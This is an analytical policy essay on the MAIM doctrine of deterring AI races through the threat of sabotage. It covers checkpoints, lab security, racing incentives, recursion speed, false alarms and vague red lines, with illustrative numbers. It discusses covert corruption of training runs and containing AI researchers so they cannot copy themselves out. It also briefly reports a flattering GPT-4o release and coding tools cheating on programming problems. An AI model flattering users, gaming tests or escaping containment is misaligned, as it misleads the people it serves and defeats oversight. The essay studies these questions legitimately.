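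Checkpoints take up little space compared with the data centre that produces them. At 16 bytes per parameter, a generous allowance, a checkpoint of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would be about 11 terabytes. Ukrainian hackers destroyed 300 terabytes of data when they attacked the Russian data centre OwenCloud.ru in April 2024, according to War on the Rocks. A laboratory could easily keep dozens of checkpoints in different places, including some on drives not connected to any network.

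How much an attack costs depends on what it damages and how soon anyone notices. Take a 100-day training run.

- **Deleted data:** Hackers wipe the servers on day 70. With hourly checkpoints stored elsewhere, the project loses an hour of training and however long it takes to make the system safe again.
- **Destroyed hardware:** Missiles destroy the site on day 70. The project keeps its 70 days of progress but cannot continue until it finds another suitable cluster, which could take months.
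- **Hidden corruption:** A saboteur begins to corrupt the run on day 40 and nobody notices until day 70. The engineers have to return to day 40 and lose 30 days. If they cannot tell when the corruption began, they may have to start again.

Checkpoints are a good defence against deletion but a weaker one against corruption, because copies saved after the corruption also contain the damage. Developers can reduce this weakness by keeping old checkpoints and testing the model often. A saboteur who wants to stay hidden then has to do less damage or do it more slowly. This is one reason Abecassis expected sabotage to delay projects more often than stop them.

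After the attacks on Amazon and Yandex, customers with backups elsewhere could move their work, while some of those without them lost their data for good. Backups could not replace either company's ruined equipment. A threatening state that wanted to stop a well-prepared project would therefore have to destroy its chips or block access to them, and might have to do so repeatedly. The same would be true of an intelligence recursion, since a laboratory could save the AI researchers' weights, code and experimental results, then restart the researchers on whatever chips it had left.

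Each additional copy of the weights gives a thief another target, so RAND advised developers to keep weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Copies moved abroad may also be hard to reach during an attack. Ukraine moved data abroad in 2022 to protect it from Russian missiles, but then depended on network connections that Russia could also attack (Atlantic Council, 2026). This is less of a problem for checkpoints, which a developer needs only after something has gone wrong and could transport by hand.

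### Secure against terrorists, exposed to superpowers

"Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes MAIM, calls for AI projects to stay exposed to rival states but closed to terrorists and criminals, but much of the security that keeps out thieves also keeps out saboteurs. A thief has to read a model's weights and send them out of the building, while a saboteur has to change the weights, the data or the code, but both usually start by breaking into a network or recruiting someone with access. Background checks, stronger logins and tighter limits on who can reach the model therefore make both theft and sabotage harder.

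Some security measures work better against theft than against sabotage, or vice versa. A limit on how much data can leave a data centre hinders a thief who needs terabytes, but not a saboteur who wants to alter a few lines of code. Checks for unauthorised changes to training software do more to prevent sabotage than theft. In principle, a developer could limit outgoing data but neglect these checks, protecting its weights while leaving itself open to sabotage. No company would want to do this, because criminals could hold its training run to ransom and an angry employee could ruin it.

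Hendrycks and colleagues want laboratories to be secure enough to withstand "well-resourced terrorist organizations" and insiders with ideological motives, but not the most capable states. They recommend multi-factor authentication, access to weights only for those who need it, programmes to detect disloyal insiders and government help with vetting staff. This is about level 3 on RAND's scale, perhaps with some of level 4.

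The paper argues against going further, partly for practical reasons. Closing every route for espionage could take years of intense effort. It says that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing all of them would send talent abroad, and the company would have to move its remaining researchers to an isolated place. The paper concludes that such measures would not keep out a superpower and would raise the risk of escalation under MAIM.

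If a superpower can get past even these defences, the conflict between preventing theft and allowing sabotage is less serious than it seems, because a laboratory could do its best against criminals and still be exposed to China. That was plausible in 2025, but the gap between what criminals and states can do may not last. The same paper warns that AI could give rogue actors tools as powerful as Stuxnet, which previously only states or highly skilled specialists could make. To stay safe from criminals with such tools, a laboratory would have to keep improving its security, and its defences might end up stopping many states too. The gap may remain if AI helps attacking states as much as it helps criminals, but nobody can adjust a laboratory's security precisely enough to guarantee that it stops criminals but not states.

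The paper's advice on controlling AI creates a second difficulty. The paper calls an intelligence recursion ill-advised for now, but suggests that anyone who attempts one should consider cutting the AI systems off from outside networks, so that they cannot copy themselves elsewhere, and watching them closely for tampering. These precautions would also make remote sabotage harder, so a responsible laboratory would be best protected during the activity that MAIM is meant to let rivals disrupt. Insiders could still do damage, and an attack on the power supply would not require network access. But covert cyber sabotage, the option least likely to start a war, would be much less useful.

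Delaney states the policy implication more bluntly than *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM. On this view, those who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not pursue level 5 security. Weaker security would let rivals see more of a project's work and make their cyberattacks more effective, so they would have less reason to use missiles. Those who prefer the race should harden data centres early, in case AI development has to go underground. A government that relied on MAIM would have to discourage its own companies from adopting the best available protection, so whether it does this is a useful test of how seriously it takes MAIM.

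American officials would find it difficult to justify to the public leaving a project's security weak enough for Chinese spies to monitor it, because those spies could also steal its models. Hendrycks and colleagues accept some of this risk, since they think that publishing a dangerous model could do far more harm than losing it to a rival superpower. But if the rival guarded the stolen model badly, terrorists could then steal it.

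Each state would also do best by protecting its own projects while its rival's stayed exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues propose formal understandings against fortifying data centres, but a state could more easily check that its rival had not built bunkers than that it had not strengthened its software security. Without a reliable check, an American laboratory that stopped at level 3 would be relying on Chinese laboratories to do the same.

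### Is hardening a sign of hostile intent?

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a state confirms its hostile intent when it hardens its project and refuses inspection. Whether this is true depends on how often states with peaceful aims would do the same.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is preparing a bid for dominance, and a 90% chance that a rival preparing one would harden its data centres. If only 5% of peaceful states harden theirs, seeing the rival do so should raise the government's estimate to 67%. If 60% of peaceful states do so, because they fear drones or thieves, the estimate should rise only to 14%. These numbers are invented, but the attacks of 2026 have brought the real situation closer to the second case. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the UAE was considering underground construction at its AI campus and also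 at Dubai's new airport, where nobody would take it as a sign of a bid for dominance.

Some kinds of physical hardening would still be informative. Drone defences in the Gulf have an obvious explanation. A deep bunker for a giant training cluster in the American interior or western China would be harder to explain, since no ordinary threat would justify the cost and delay. A rival could watch the excavation by satellite for years, but the project would be most vulnerable while it was unfinished. The rival would have to choose between attacking a site that had done nothing dangerous yet and waiting until it was much harder to damage.

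A state's refusal to allow inspections is weaker evidence of hostile aims than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. A state that plans to dominate its rivals would refuse, but so might a peaceful one that expected inspectors to note where its defences were weak. Accepting would be stronger evidence of peaceful aims than refusing would be of hostile ones, at least if inspectors could see the whole project.

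Digital hardening is even more difficult to interpret. Anthropic announced its delay and gave its reasons, but a suspicious foreign government could read this as preparation for a more dangerous training run. The government could not easily check, and a laboratory might be improving its security for both reasons. Most companies would not announce such improvements in any detail, since this would help attackers. A rival might notice only that its spies had lost access, and would then have less information to judge why.

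## Racing to finish before sabotage arrives

A state that fears sabotage may prefer to finish its project quickly rather than spend time building bunkers and better security. Mazarr's essay proposing mutual restraint restates the argument, from RAND's March 2025 commentary, that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks can use it to prevent the attack, which amounts to "a veto power on the other's MAIM strategy". The threat of sabotage would then encourage states to race, even though it is meant to slow them all down.

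The argument that sabotage threats encourage racing works only if finishing AGI would quickly protect the state and the state can move faster than it already does. Speeding up must also not provoke rivals into attacking so much earlier that the state loses the time it gained.

### What finishing first would protect

MAIM's supporters more or less accept that finishing would protect a state from sabotage. As Wildeford and Delaney summarise their case, the first state to reach superintelligence could improve its cyber offence and defence. Covert sabotage would probably stop working first, because a state can repair software without building anything. Protection against missiles would take longer, because the state would need to manufacture interceptors. It might try to deter a missile strike by threatening retaliation with new weapons, but it would have to build those too, or convince its rival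 that they existed.

Mazarr doubts that there will be a finish line. In the same essay, he predicts that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Its advantages will often take years to become tangible, he expects, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to produce goods. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack, because nobody could test such a defence under real conditions and the other side could respond with decoys or different delivery systems.

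The RAND argument is therefore strongest against people who share MAIM's premises. Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage soon after it arrives should expect it to bring protection from sabotage too. If Mazarr is right that change will be gradual, a state gains much less by sprinting, but its rivals also have less reason to threaten sabotage. Leaders might still sprint if they wrongly expected a decisive advantage, and Mazarr accepts that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality.

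### The arithmetic of haste

Suppose disabling attacks come at random, on average once every ten months. The probability that a project survives for t months is then e^(−t/10), which is 9% for 24 months, 30% for 12 months, and 55% for 6 months. Cutting the schedule from two years to one more than triples the chance of finishing.

Haste may also raise the monthly risk. A crash programme hires more people, any of whom might leak information, and its building work and chip purchases are more likely to alarm a rival. In this example, survival depends only on the monthly risk multiplied by the number of months, so a state that halves its schedule gains nothing if it doubles the monthly risk.

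| Length of project | One attack every 10 months | One every 5 months | One every 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 9% | 0.8% | Practically zero |
| 12 months | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 6 months | 55% | 30% | 9% |

If halving the schedule from 24 months to 12 raised the monthly risk by only half, the chance of survival would be 17%. That is better than 9%, but most of the benefit of finishing sooner would be lost. The chance would also be 17% if the monthly risk stayed the same but the state needed another six months to turn superintelligence into working defences, because a 12-month project would then be exposed for 18 months.

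The risk of sabotage is unlikely to stay constant throughout a project. In Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programmes, a state tolerates a rival's programme until it seems close to success. If attacks on a two-year project come at an average rate of 0.02 a month for the first 18 months and 0.3 a month for the last six, the project has a 12% chance of surviving. Halving the length of the early stage raises this only to 14%, whereas halving the length of the final stage raises it to 28%. A state in this position should therefore work at an ordinary pace until its rivals are alarmed, and then work as fast as it can.

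Sabotage that only delays a project gives less reason to hurry than sabotage that ends it. If each attack took three months to repair, 24 months of work would take about 31 months on average, and 12 months of work about 16. Both projects would still finish, the faster one first. The incentive to race is therefore strongest when sabotage is effective enough to end a project, which is also when MAIM deters best.

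### How long a recursion would last

Under MAIM, the intelligence recursion is the most dangerous stage for a project, so whether a sprint can succeed depends largely on how long the recursion lasts. Abecassis warned in MIRI's essay that a recursion might end before a rival could identify it and respond, but gave no figure for its length. Hendrycks and Khoja interpret this as a worry about a recursion lasting days to weeks, and reply that most projections put it at months to years.

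In the same reply, they give a less reassuring estimate when they argue that a recursion threatens other states. They write that a developer might gain an overwhelming lead "only shortly after undertaking machine-speed AI research". "Shortly" could mean several months, so the two statements don't contradict each other. But a faster recursion gives rivals a stronger motive for sabotage and less time to carry it out, and MAIM works only if they have both the motive and the time.

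If recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could use the inspections MAIM proposes to enforce an earlier one. This would help only if the inspections were already working when recursion began.

### The pace of AI research in late 2026

When Hendrycks and Khoja replied to their critics in September 2025, there was little direct evidence about how much AI could accelerate its own development, but there is more now. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached up to 27 hours. If horizons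 kept doubling at that rate for another year, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which assessed Anthropic and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Growth in training compute did not explain the faster pace. However, the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

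Doubling the pace takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, which allows for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported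 a gain of about twelve times.

Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but says that naively extrapolating the compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. The same square-root rule suggests that a recursion might take longer than days. If full automation multiplied research labour by 100 and left compute unchanged, algorithms would improve ten times as fast. Five years of algorithmic progress at the old rate would then take six months, or longer once new ideas became scarce.

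The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, brought its forecasts forward in response to METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. That is roughly when a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI, so it is close to MAIM's red line. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. If both arrive in 2027, they will be less than a year apart.

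Recursive self-improvement may also be slower. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, sees strong evidence that AI will automate research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The speed-up so far rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments will hold back research. The shortage could still become serious later, when far more AI researchers want to run experiments on the same chips.

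Models may also be limited by their judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong. AI systems doing research would not yet be fully autonomous if they still needed people to make such choices.

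The evidence now suggests that a recursion is more likely to take several months to a year or two than days or many years. This is towards the short end of the range Hendrycks and Khoja gave. The estimate is uncertain because nobody has yet observed a recursion from start to finish, and the most relevant evidence comes from a single company.

### The time a rival would have

A rival has to notice the recursion, decide what to do and carry out an attack that works. The acceleration at Anthropic suggests how long noticing can take. Progress there sped up after October 2025, but the public learned the size of the change only on 5 November 2026, when METR published its partly redacted findings and AP (2026) reported them. Anyone relying on public information was about a year late. A government with spies inside the company might have known much earlier, and a full recursion would be a more dramatic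 change than a doubling of the pace.

Forecasts can give some warning, but they are not precise enough to time an attack. Lifland and colleagues' methods gave median arrival dates for the superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Even their most aggressive model, less than three months before METR's findings appeared, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be accelerating progress as much as those findings implied. A foreign intelligence service might have better information about some laboratories, but it could be just as wrong about what would follow.

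Acceleration helps the rival in one way, because most of the progress comes late. Suppose a recursion lasts a year, begins at twice the old pace of progress and doubles its pace every three months. It would achieve 7.5 years of ordinary progress, but only 1.5 years' worth in the first six months. A rival that took six months to notice, decide and attack would still prevent four-fifths of the progress. If it hesitated for another three months, the project would gain two more years' worth, more than in the first six months. A short delay at the start therefore matters little, but the progress lost to each further month of debate rises steeply.

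A rival could save time by preparing its attack in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect military cyber units to do this routinely, so most of the delay would come from detection and decision-making. A president or party leader might approve a covert cyberattack within days, but would surely want more certainty before firing missiles at a nuclear power. If the recursion lasted three months, there might be time only for the cyberattack. A rival that expected so little time would also be tempted to strike before the recursion started.

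Finishing first may protect a state for less time than assumed in the RAND argument. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. China would then have many of the same tools for attack and defence, although it would need enough chips to use them on a similar scale.

### Racing that would happen anyway

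Most of the pressure to race has little to do with sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A mathematical model from RAND represents the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks. Companies also want customers and investors. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled even though no government had publicly threatened to sabotage it.

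It is therefore hard to know how much faster a threatened laboratory could go. A government could give it more money, approve power plants quickly, merge it with its competitors or make it divert chips from paying customers. Some of these measures would attract attention, since customers would notice if a popular service became slow or disappeared. Burying or scattering the project would slow it down, so a state could not easily do either while racing. It could more easily keep quiet about the project's models, because that takes little time.

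A threat of sabotage would probably matter most when a state or company would otherwise pause, as in Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model. In the example with one attack every ten months, a six-week pause would reduce a project's chance of survival by about 13%, however long the project was. Without such a threat, a company that paused would risk losing some of its lead, but not the whole project.

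A pause would be safer if rivals could see it and stopped attacking while it lasted. Supporters of MAIM could reasonably hope for this, since the threat is meant to reward restraint. But a rival that cannot see inside the laboratory cannot tell whether work has paused or moved out of sight, so a state that wanted to pause would have to trust its rival's intelligence service to recognize the pause.

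### What haste does to safety work

Safety testing is one of the easiest parts of an AI project to shorten. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition was already shortening it in 2025. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind allowed each company to relax its safeguards if others did.

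Brundage acknowledges that companies may have become better at testing. But if that explained the whole change, they should also have fixed more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems. These are commercial products, but Brundage expects similar shortcuts to do more damage as AI improves and armed forces adopt it.

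A hypothetical example shows how a threat of sabotage might add to this pressure. Suppose a careful project takes 24 months and has an 80% chance of producing a superintelligence that its makers can control, while a hasty one takes 12 months and has a 40% chance. If nobody attacks, the careful project is better. But if a disabling attack comes every ten months on average, the careful project has a 7% chance of surviving and producing a superintelligence its makers can control, compared with 12% for the hasty one.

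| Project | Stopped by sabotage | Finished and controlled | Finished and uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no threat | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Careful, with threat | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Hasty, with threat | 70% | 12% | 18% |

A government that cared only about winning would rush, making an uncontrolled superintelligence about ten times as likely as if the project had stayed careful under the same threat. The risk would still be slightly lower than with no threat, because sabotage would stop most rushed projects. MAIM could therefore make each finished project more dangerous without making a loss of control more likely overall. Much would depend on how well the attacks worked. With one attack every 20 months, the rushed project would end in an uncontrolled superintelligence 33% of the time.

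The government might also fear losing control of its own AI. If it assigns no value to failure through sabotage, it should rush in this example only if it thinks losing control would be less than about 30% as bad as success would be good. A government that took the danger seriously would keep to the careful schedule or give up. MAIM's supporters want governments to take it seriously, and the more they succeed, the less the threat of sabotage will encourage shortcuts.

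### The case for a faster race

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that a faster race could be more stable. Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from the long period before AGI, when states are uncertain about each other's capabilities, intentions and limits. Uncertainty leads them to assume the worst, as it did between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period would leave less time for mistakes. AGI might then help leaders predict how rivals would react to a blockade or sanctions, making them less likely to start a war by accident.

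Like the case for haste, Kreps's argument is that a shorter dangerous period helps if the monthly risk does not rise. Kreps assumes enough openness to keep that risk from rising, with governments and companies following one another's progress through published test results, information about models and estimates of computing power. The argument does not support racing in secret, which would shorten the period but make each month more uncertain.

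The threat of sabotage makes that openness harder. A state that published accurate results would help its rivals choose when to attack, so it would have reason to publish less as it approached a red line. Kreps notes that even without sabotage, a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that does not, and suggests proceeding in small, verifiable steps. Those steps would be easier if states had first promised not to attack each other's projects, as Mazarr recommends.

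Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, although systems with some of its properties might come sooner. If the forecasts from late 2026 are even roughly right, the uncertain period will be much shorter. On Kreps's reasoning, a shorter period should be welcome, but it would also give governments far less time to agree on what to disclose. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people, and sees the speed itself as a danger. AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months, whereas diplomats and armed forces took years to develop the habits that stabilised the Cold War.

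### Sabotage as a brake and a warning

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the racing objection by pointing out that a threatening state can start with small disruptions instead of waiting to make a single decisive attack. Small disruptions slow the project and signal that worse will follow if it continues. The delay also gives the state more time to prepare a decisive attack. If small disruptions add three months to a 12-month project that faces, on average, one disabling attack every ten months, its chance of finishing falls from 30% to 22%.

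Delaying a project and warning the state behind it may require different kinds of sabotage. Covert interference works best when engineers mistake it for an ordinary fault, but then nobody receives a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked. That is true of the delay, but a state that cannot tell who attacked it, or whether anyone did, won't know whom to negotiate with or what it should stop doing. The attacker could privately claim responsibility, but this would reveal what it can do and might invite retaliation.

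Even a clear warning of sabotage can lead a government either to negotiate or to hurry. Suppose the warning convinces a state developing AGI that disabling attacks will come every five months on average, instead of every ten. The chance of completing a 12-month project falls from 30% to 9%, which might persuade the government to negotiate. But if the laboratory can finish in six months, the chance returns to 30%, so the government has a reason to hurry. Graduated sabotage is therefore more likely to restrain a project that is already going as fast as it can than one that could still speed up by skipping safety tests or diverting chips from customers.

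## Attacking early on uncertain evidence

Critics of MAIM predict that a state whose rival hides, hardens or hurries its AI project will attack sooner, on weaker evidence and with more force. Whether the state does so depends largely on how good its evidence is and what it expects to happen if it waits.

### How often an alarm would be false

Suppose an intelligence agency watches 1,000 suspected AI projects, of which 50 would give their owners a decisive advantage. The agency flags 80% of those 50 and mistakenly flags 10% of the other 950. That makes 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a flagged project has about a 30% chance of being decisive. Even though the agency is fairly good at its job, most of its alarms are false because harmless projects are so much more common.

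If better concealment cuts the detection rate to 50%, the agency raises 25 correct alarms and the same 95 false ones. About 21% of flagged projects are then decisive, and half the decisive projects go unnoticed. The agency could try to catch 80% again by acting on fainter signs, such as a researcher who stops publishing. If this tripled the false alarms, only 12% of flagged projects would be decisive.

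| Situation | Correct alarms | False alarms | Decisive projects missed | Chance that a flagged project is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before concealment | 40 | 95 | 10 | 30% |
| After concealment | 25 | 95 | 25 | 21% |
| After concealment, acting on fainter signs | 40 | 285 | 10 | 12% |

No country has 1,000 such projects. A real agency might watch ten and review each twice a year. If all ten were harmless and the agency's errors were independent, it would have an 88% chance of raising at least one false alarm within the year. In practice, the same odd-looking data centre would probably mislead the agency at every review, so the true figure would be lower.

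A government's prior beliefs matter as much as the quality of its intelligence. If it thought that 20% of suspected projects were decisive, rather than 5%, it would put the chance that a flagged project was decisive at 56%, even after concealment. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, applies the factors that push states towards preventive war to AGI. The newsletter Import AI quotes the main finding from a later version, that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

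Those beliefs are close to MAIM's own premises. Import AI describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments: explaining how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely, but saying little would leave leaders unprepared. MAIM's supporters can't avoid this dilemma, because a government that doubts superintelligence would be decisive has little reason to threaten sabotage or to fear it. Some specialists do have such doubts. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the idea that a rival's progress could open a window for a disarming strike as an example of the hype around military AI.

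### Attacking now or waiting

Weak evidence is normally a reason to wait. Suppose a rival's success would do 100 units of harm to the threatening state. Covert sabotage would bring that state 10 units of harm, mainly through retaliation and the exposure of its methods, and would stop the project 80% of the time. A missile strike would bring it 50 units of harm and work 90% of the time.

The agency has flagged a project that has a 30% chance of being decisive. If the state does nothing, its expected loss is 30. If it sabotages the project now, it loses 10 from the attack itself and still has a 6% chance of losing 100, so its expected loss is 16. But if three more months of spying would show whether the project is decisive, the state could wait and attack only if it is. Its expected loss would then be 9, and it would leave harmless projects alone.

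Now suppose the rival starts hardening the site, so that in three months covert sabotage will work only 30% of the time. If the state waits and learns that the project is decisive, its best remaining option is a missile strike, with an expected loss of 60. There is a 30% chance that the project is decisive, so the average loss from waiting is 18. The loss from sabotage now is 16, so the state attacks at once, even though seven in ten such attacks will hit a harmless project.

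Concealment can also lead a state to attack early, even if the project isn't hardened. If the estimated probability that the project is a threat has fallen to 21% and the state expects to learn nothing more, it gains nothing by waiting. Sabotage has an expected loss of 14, compared with 21 for leaving the project alone, so the state would attack even though nearly four in five such attacks would be mistakes.

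If the rival has already finished its protection, however, and sabotage would succeed only 30% of the time, the state would no longer attack the project that has a 30% chance of being decisive, because every form of attack would leave the state worse off than not attacking.

| Chance that the project is decisive | Best choice if the site is exposed | Best choice once the site is hardened |
|---|---|---|
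| Below 12.5% | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |
| 12.5% to 33% | Covert sabotage | Leave it alone |
| 33% to 67% | Covert sabotage | Covert sabotage |
| Above 67% | Covert sabotage | Missile strike |

So the critics' prediction is only partly right. Once the defences are finished, the threatening state is less likely to attack on weak evidence, though an attack on strong evidence would be more violent. The state is under pressure to act early while the defences are being built, or when it no longer expects to learn more.

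The numbers in the example are invented, and the harm from a missile strike on a nuclear power could be far higher than 50. If it were above 70, the state would never choose missiles, even when it was certain. Wildeford and Delaney think that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. That preference would make missile strikes less likely but early sabotage more attractive, because the state would have no good option once the site was hardened.

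Hendrycks and Khoja describe a similar danger. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The two present this as a danger of the race that MAIM would reduce. But secrecy and hardening would destroy that hope, so if threats of sabotage encourage them, the threats could make such a war more likely.

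### Gradual progress and the red line

A clear red line would reduce this guesswork, because both sides would know in advance what evidence justified an attack. But AI improves gradually, and Mazarr sees no obvious threshold at which a state should attack.

In the example above, suppose each new model raises the chance that a project is decisive by two percentage points. Preventing one such increase is worth at most 1.6 to the threatening state, which would lose 10 by carrying out covert sabotage. No single model justifies an attack, but after 15 models the chance that the project is decisive has reached 30%.

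A government that tracked the total danger would not make this mistake. It would weigh that danger against the downsides of sabotage and act at the seventh model, when the chance passed 12.5%. But it would have difficulty explaining its decision to allies, because the seventh model would look much like the sixth, which it had tolerated. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. A state that develops AI in small steps benefits from that difference at every step.

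Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make an intelligence recursion possible, creates other problems. Abecassis describes several in MIRI's essay on MAIM. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a laboratory trying to build a better programming assistant will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, so they might cross the line by accident. A model can also improve considerably after its initial training, through further training and software that lets it use tools, so a test that finds it safely below the line may soon be out of date.

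A threatening state could allow for all this by leaving a wide safety margin. But with a wider margin, more ordinary commercial projects would cross the threshold for attack, and the state would more often have to choose between attacking a harmless project and failing to carry out its threat.

### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague red line can still deter, just as people obey laws built on loose terms such as "reasonable". They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such terms, particularly fragile. They accept that a red line can be too vague, since a rival would learn almost nothing from a threat to sabotage "AGI".

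Ambiguity does help against a rival that advances in small steps. Suppose research automation is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. If a developing state knows that rivals will attack at 50, it can safely go to 49. If it knows only that the line is between 30 and 70, with every point equally likely, each step beyond 30 adds risk. A government that would accept no more than a 10% chance of attack would have to stop at 34.

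The same uncertainty lets a bolder government go further. One that would accept a 75% chance of attack would go on to 60, whereas an exact line would have stopped it at 49. Vague lines therefore work best on cautious governments, which are the easiest to deter anyway.

The comparison with law also leaves out the courts. A company that disagrees with a regulator about what is reasonable can ask a judge to decide, usually before anything irreversible happens. Under MAIM the threatening state interprets its own rule and carries out the penalty, perhaps in secret.

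American policy on Taiwan is a closer parallel, and Abecassis uses it to illustrate deterrence. The United States does not say exactly how it would respond to a Chinese invasion, but everyone would know whether an invasion had begun. With AI, a rival might be unsure where the red line was, whether anyone had crossed it and what would happen next.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to make a vague line clearer over time through talks and, if those fail, through mild sabotage. Mild sabotage also makes false alarms less dangerous. A state that ruins a week of work on a harmless model has wronged its rival but probably hasn't started a war. This is the best argument for the lower rungs of the escalation ladder and the reason hardening against covert sabotage matters so much.

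If sabotage mistakenly hit a rival's data centre that was only serving customers, the rival might wrongly conclude that any kind of AI work could be attacked, and that holding back from a recursion would not protect it.

Talks are more likely now than when MAIM appeared. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. But each side would still have to interpret the other's behaviour correctly in a crisis. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A state that paused its AI project, or limited itself to mild sabotage, could be misunderstood in the same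 way.

### The hair-trigger warning

In a March 2025 RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr predicted that these uncertainties would make MAIM very unstable. They described each side watching the other's AI development with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and wrote that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might attack too early or by mistake, but they blame the race to superintelligence for this risk, not MAIM. They argue that without cooperation, rational states would escalate anyway.

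Some formal work supports them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from mutual restraint. Cooperation brings the most economic growth in the model, but both states end up sabotaging each other, even without a doctrine of sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that threaten both sides, such as AI that escapes human control. These results depend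 on the payoffs Root chose.

The inspections that MAIM's supporters want could greatly reduce false alarms. If they cut the share of harmless projects that the agency flags from 10% to 2%, and it still detected 80% of decisive projects, a flagged project would be decisive 68% of the time instead of 30%. But MAIM in its minimal form has no inspections, and states would have to go through that stage before inspections began.

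Announcing a threat also adds pressure to attack early. A government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects will lose credibility if it sees what looks like one and does nothing. In the example of the exposed site, the expected loss was 9 from waiting three months and 16 from attacking now. If waiting also meant a loss of credibility worth more than 7, the state would do better to attack at once, although nothing about the rival's project had changed. A state that had prepared the same attack without announcing it would not face this pressure. The race explains most of the danger that RAND described, but a public threat can add to it.

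Critics of MAIM often say both that the threat is not credible and that it would put the world on a hair trigger. Mazarr makes both arguments within a few paragraphs. The claims are consistent only if they refer to different circumstances or different weapons, since a state that will never attack can't also be about to attack by mistake. Leaders might reject a missile strike in ordinary times but consider one in a panic, or they might rule out missiles but use covert sabotage freely. The second seems more likely, and it would be less terrifying than the RAND authors suggest.

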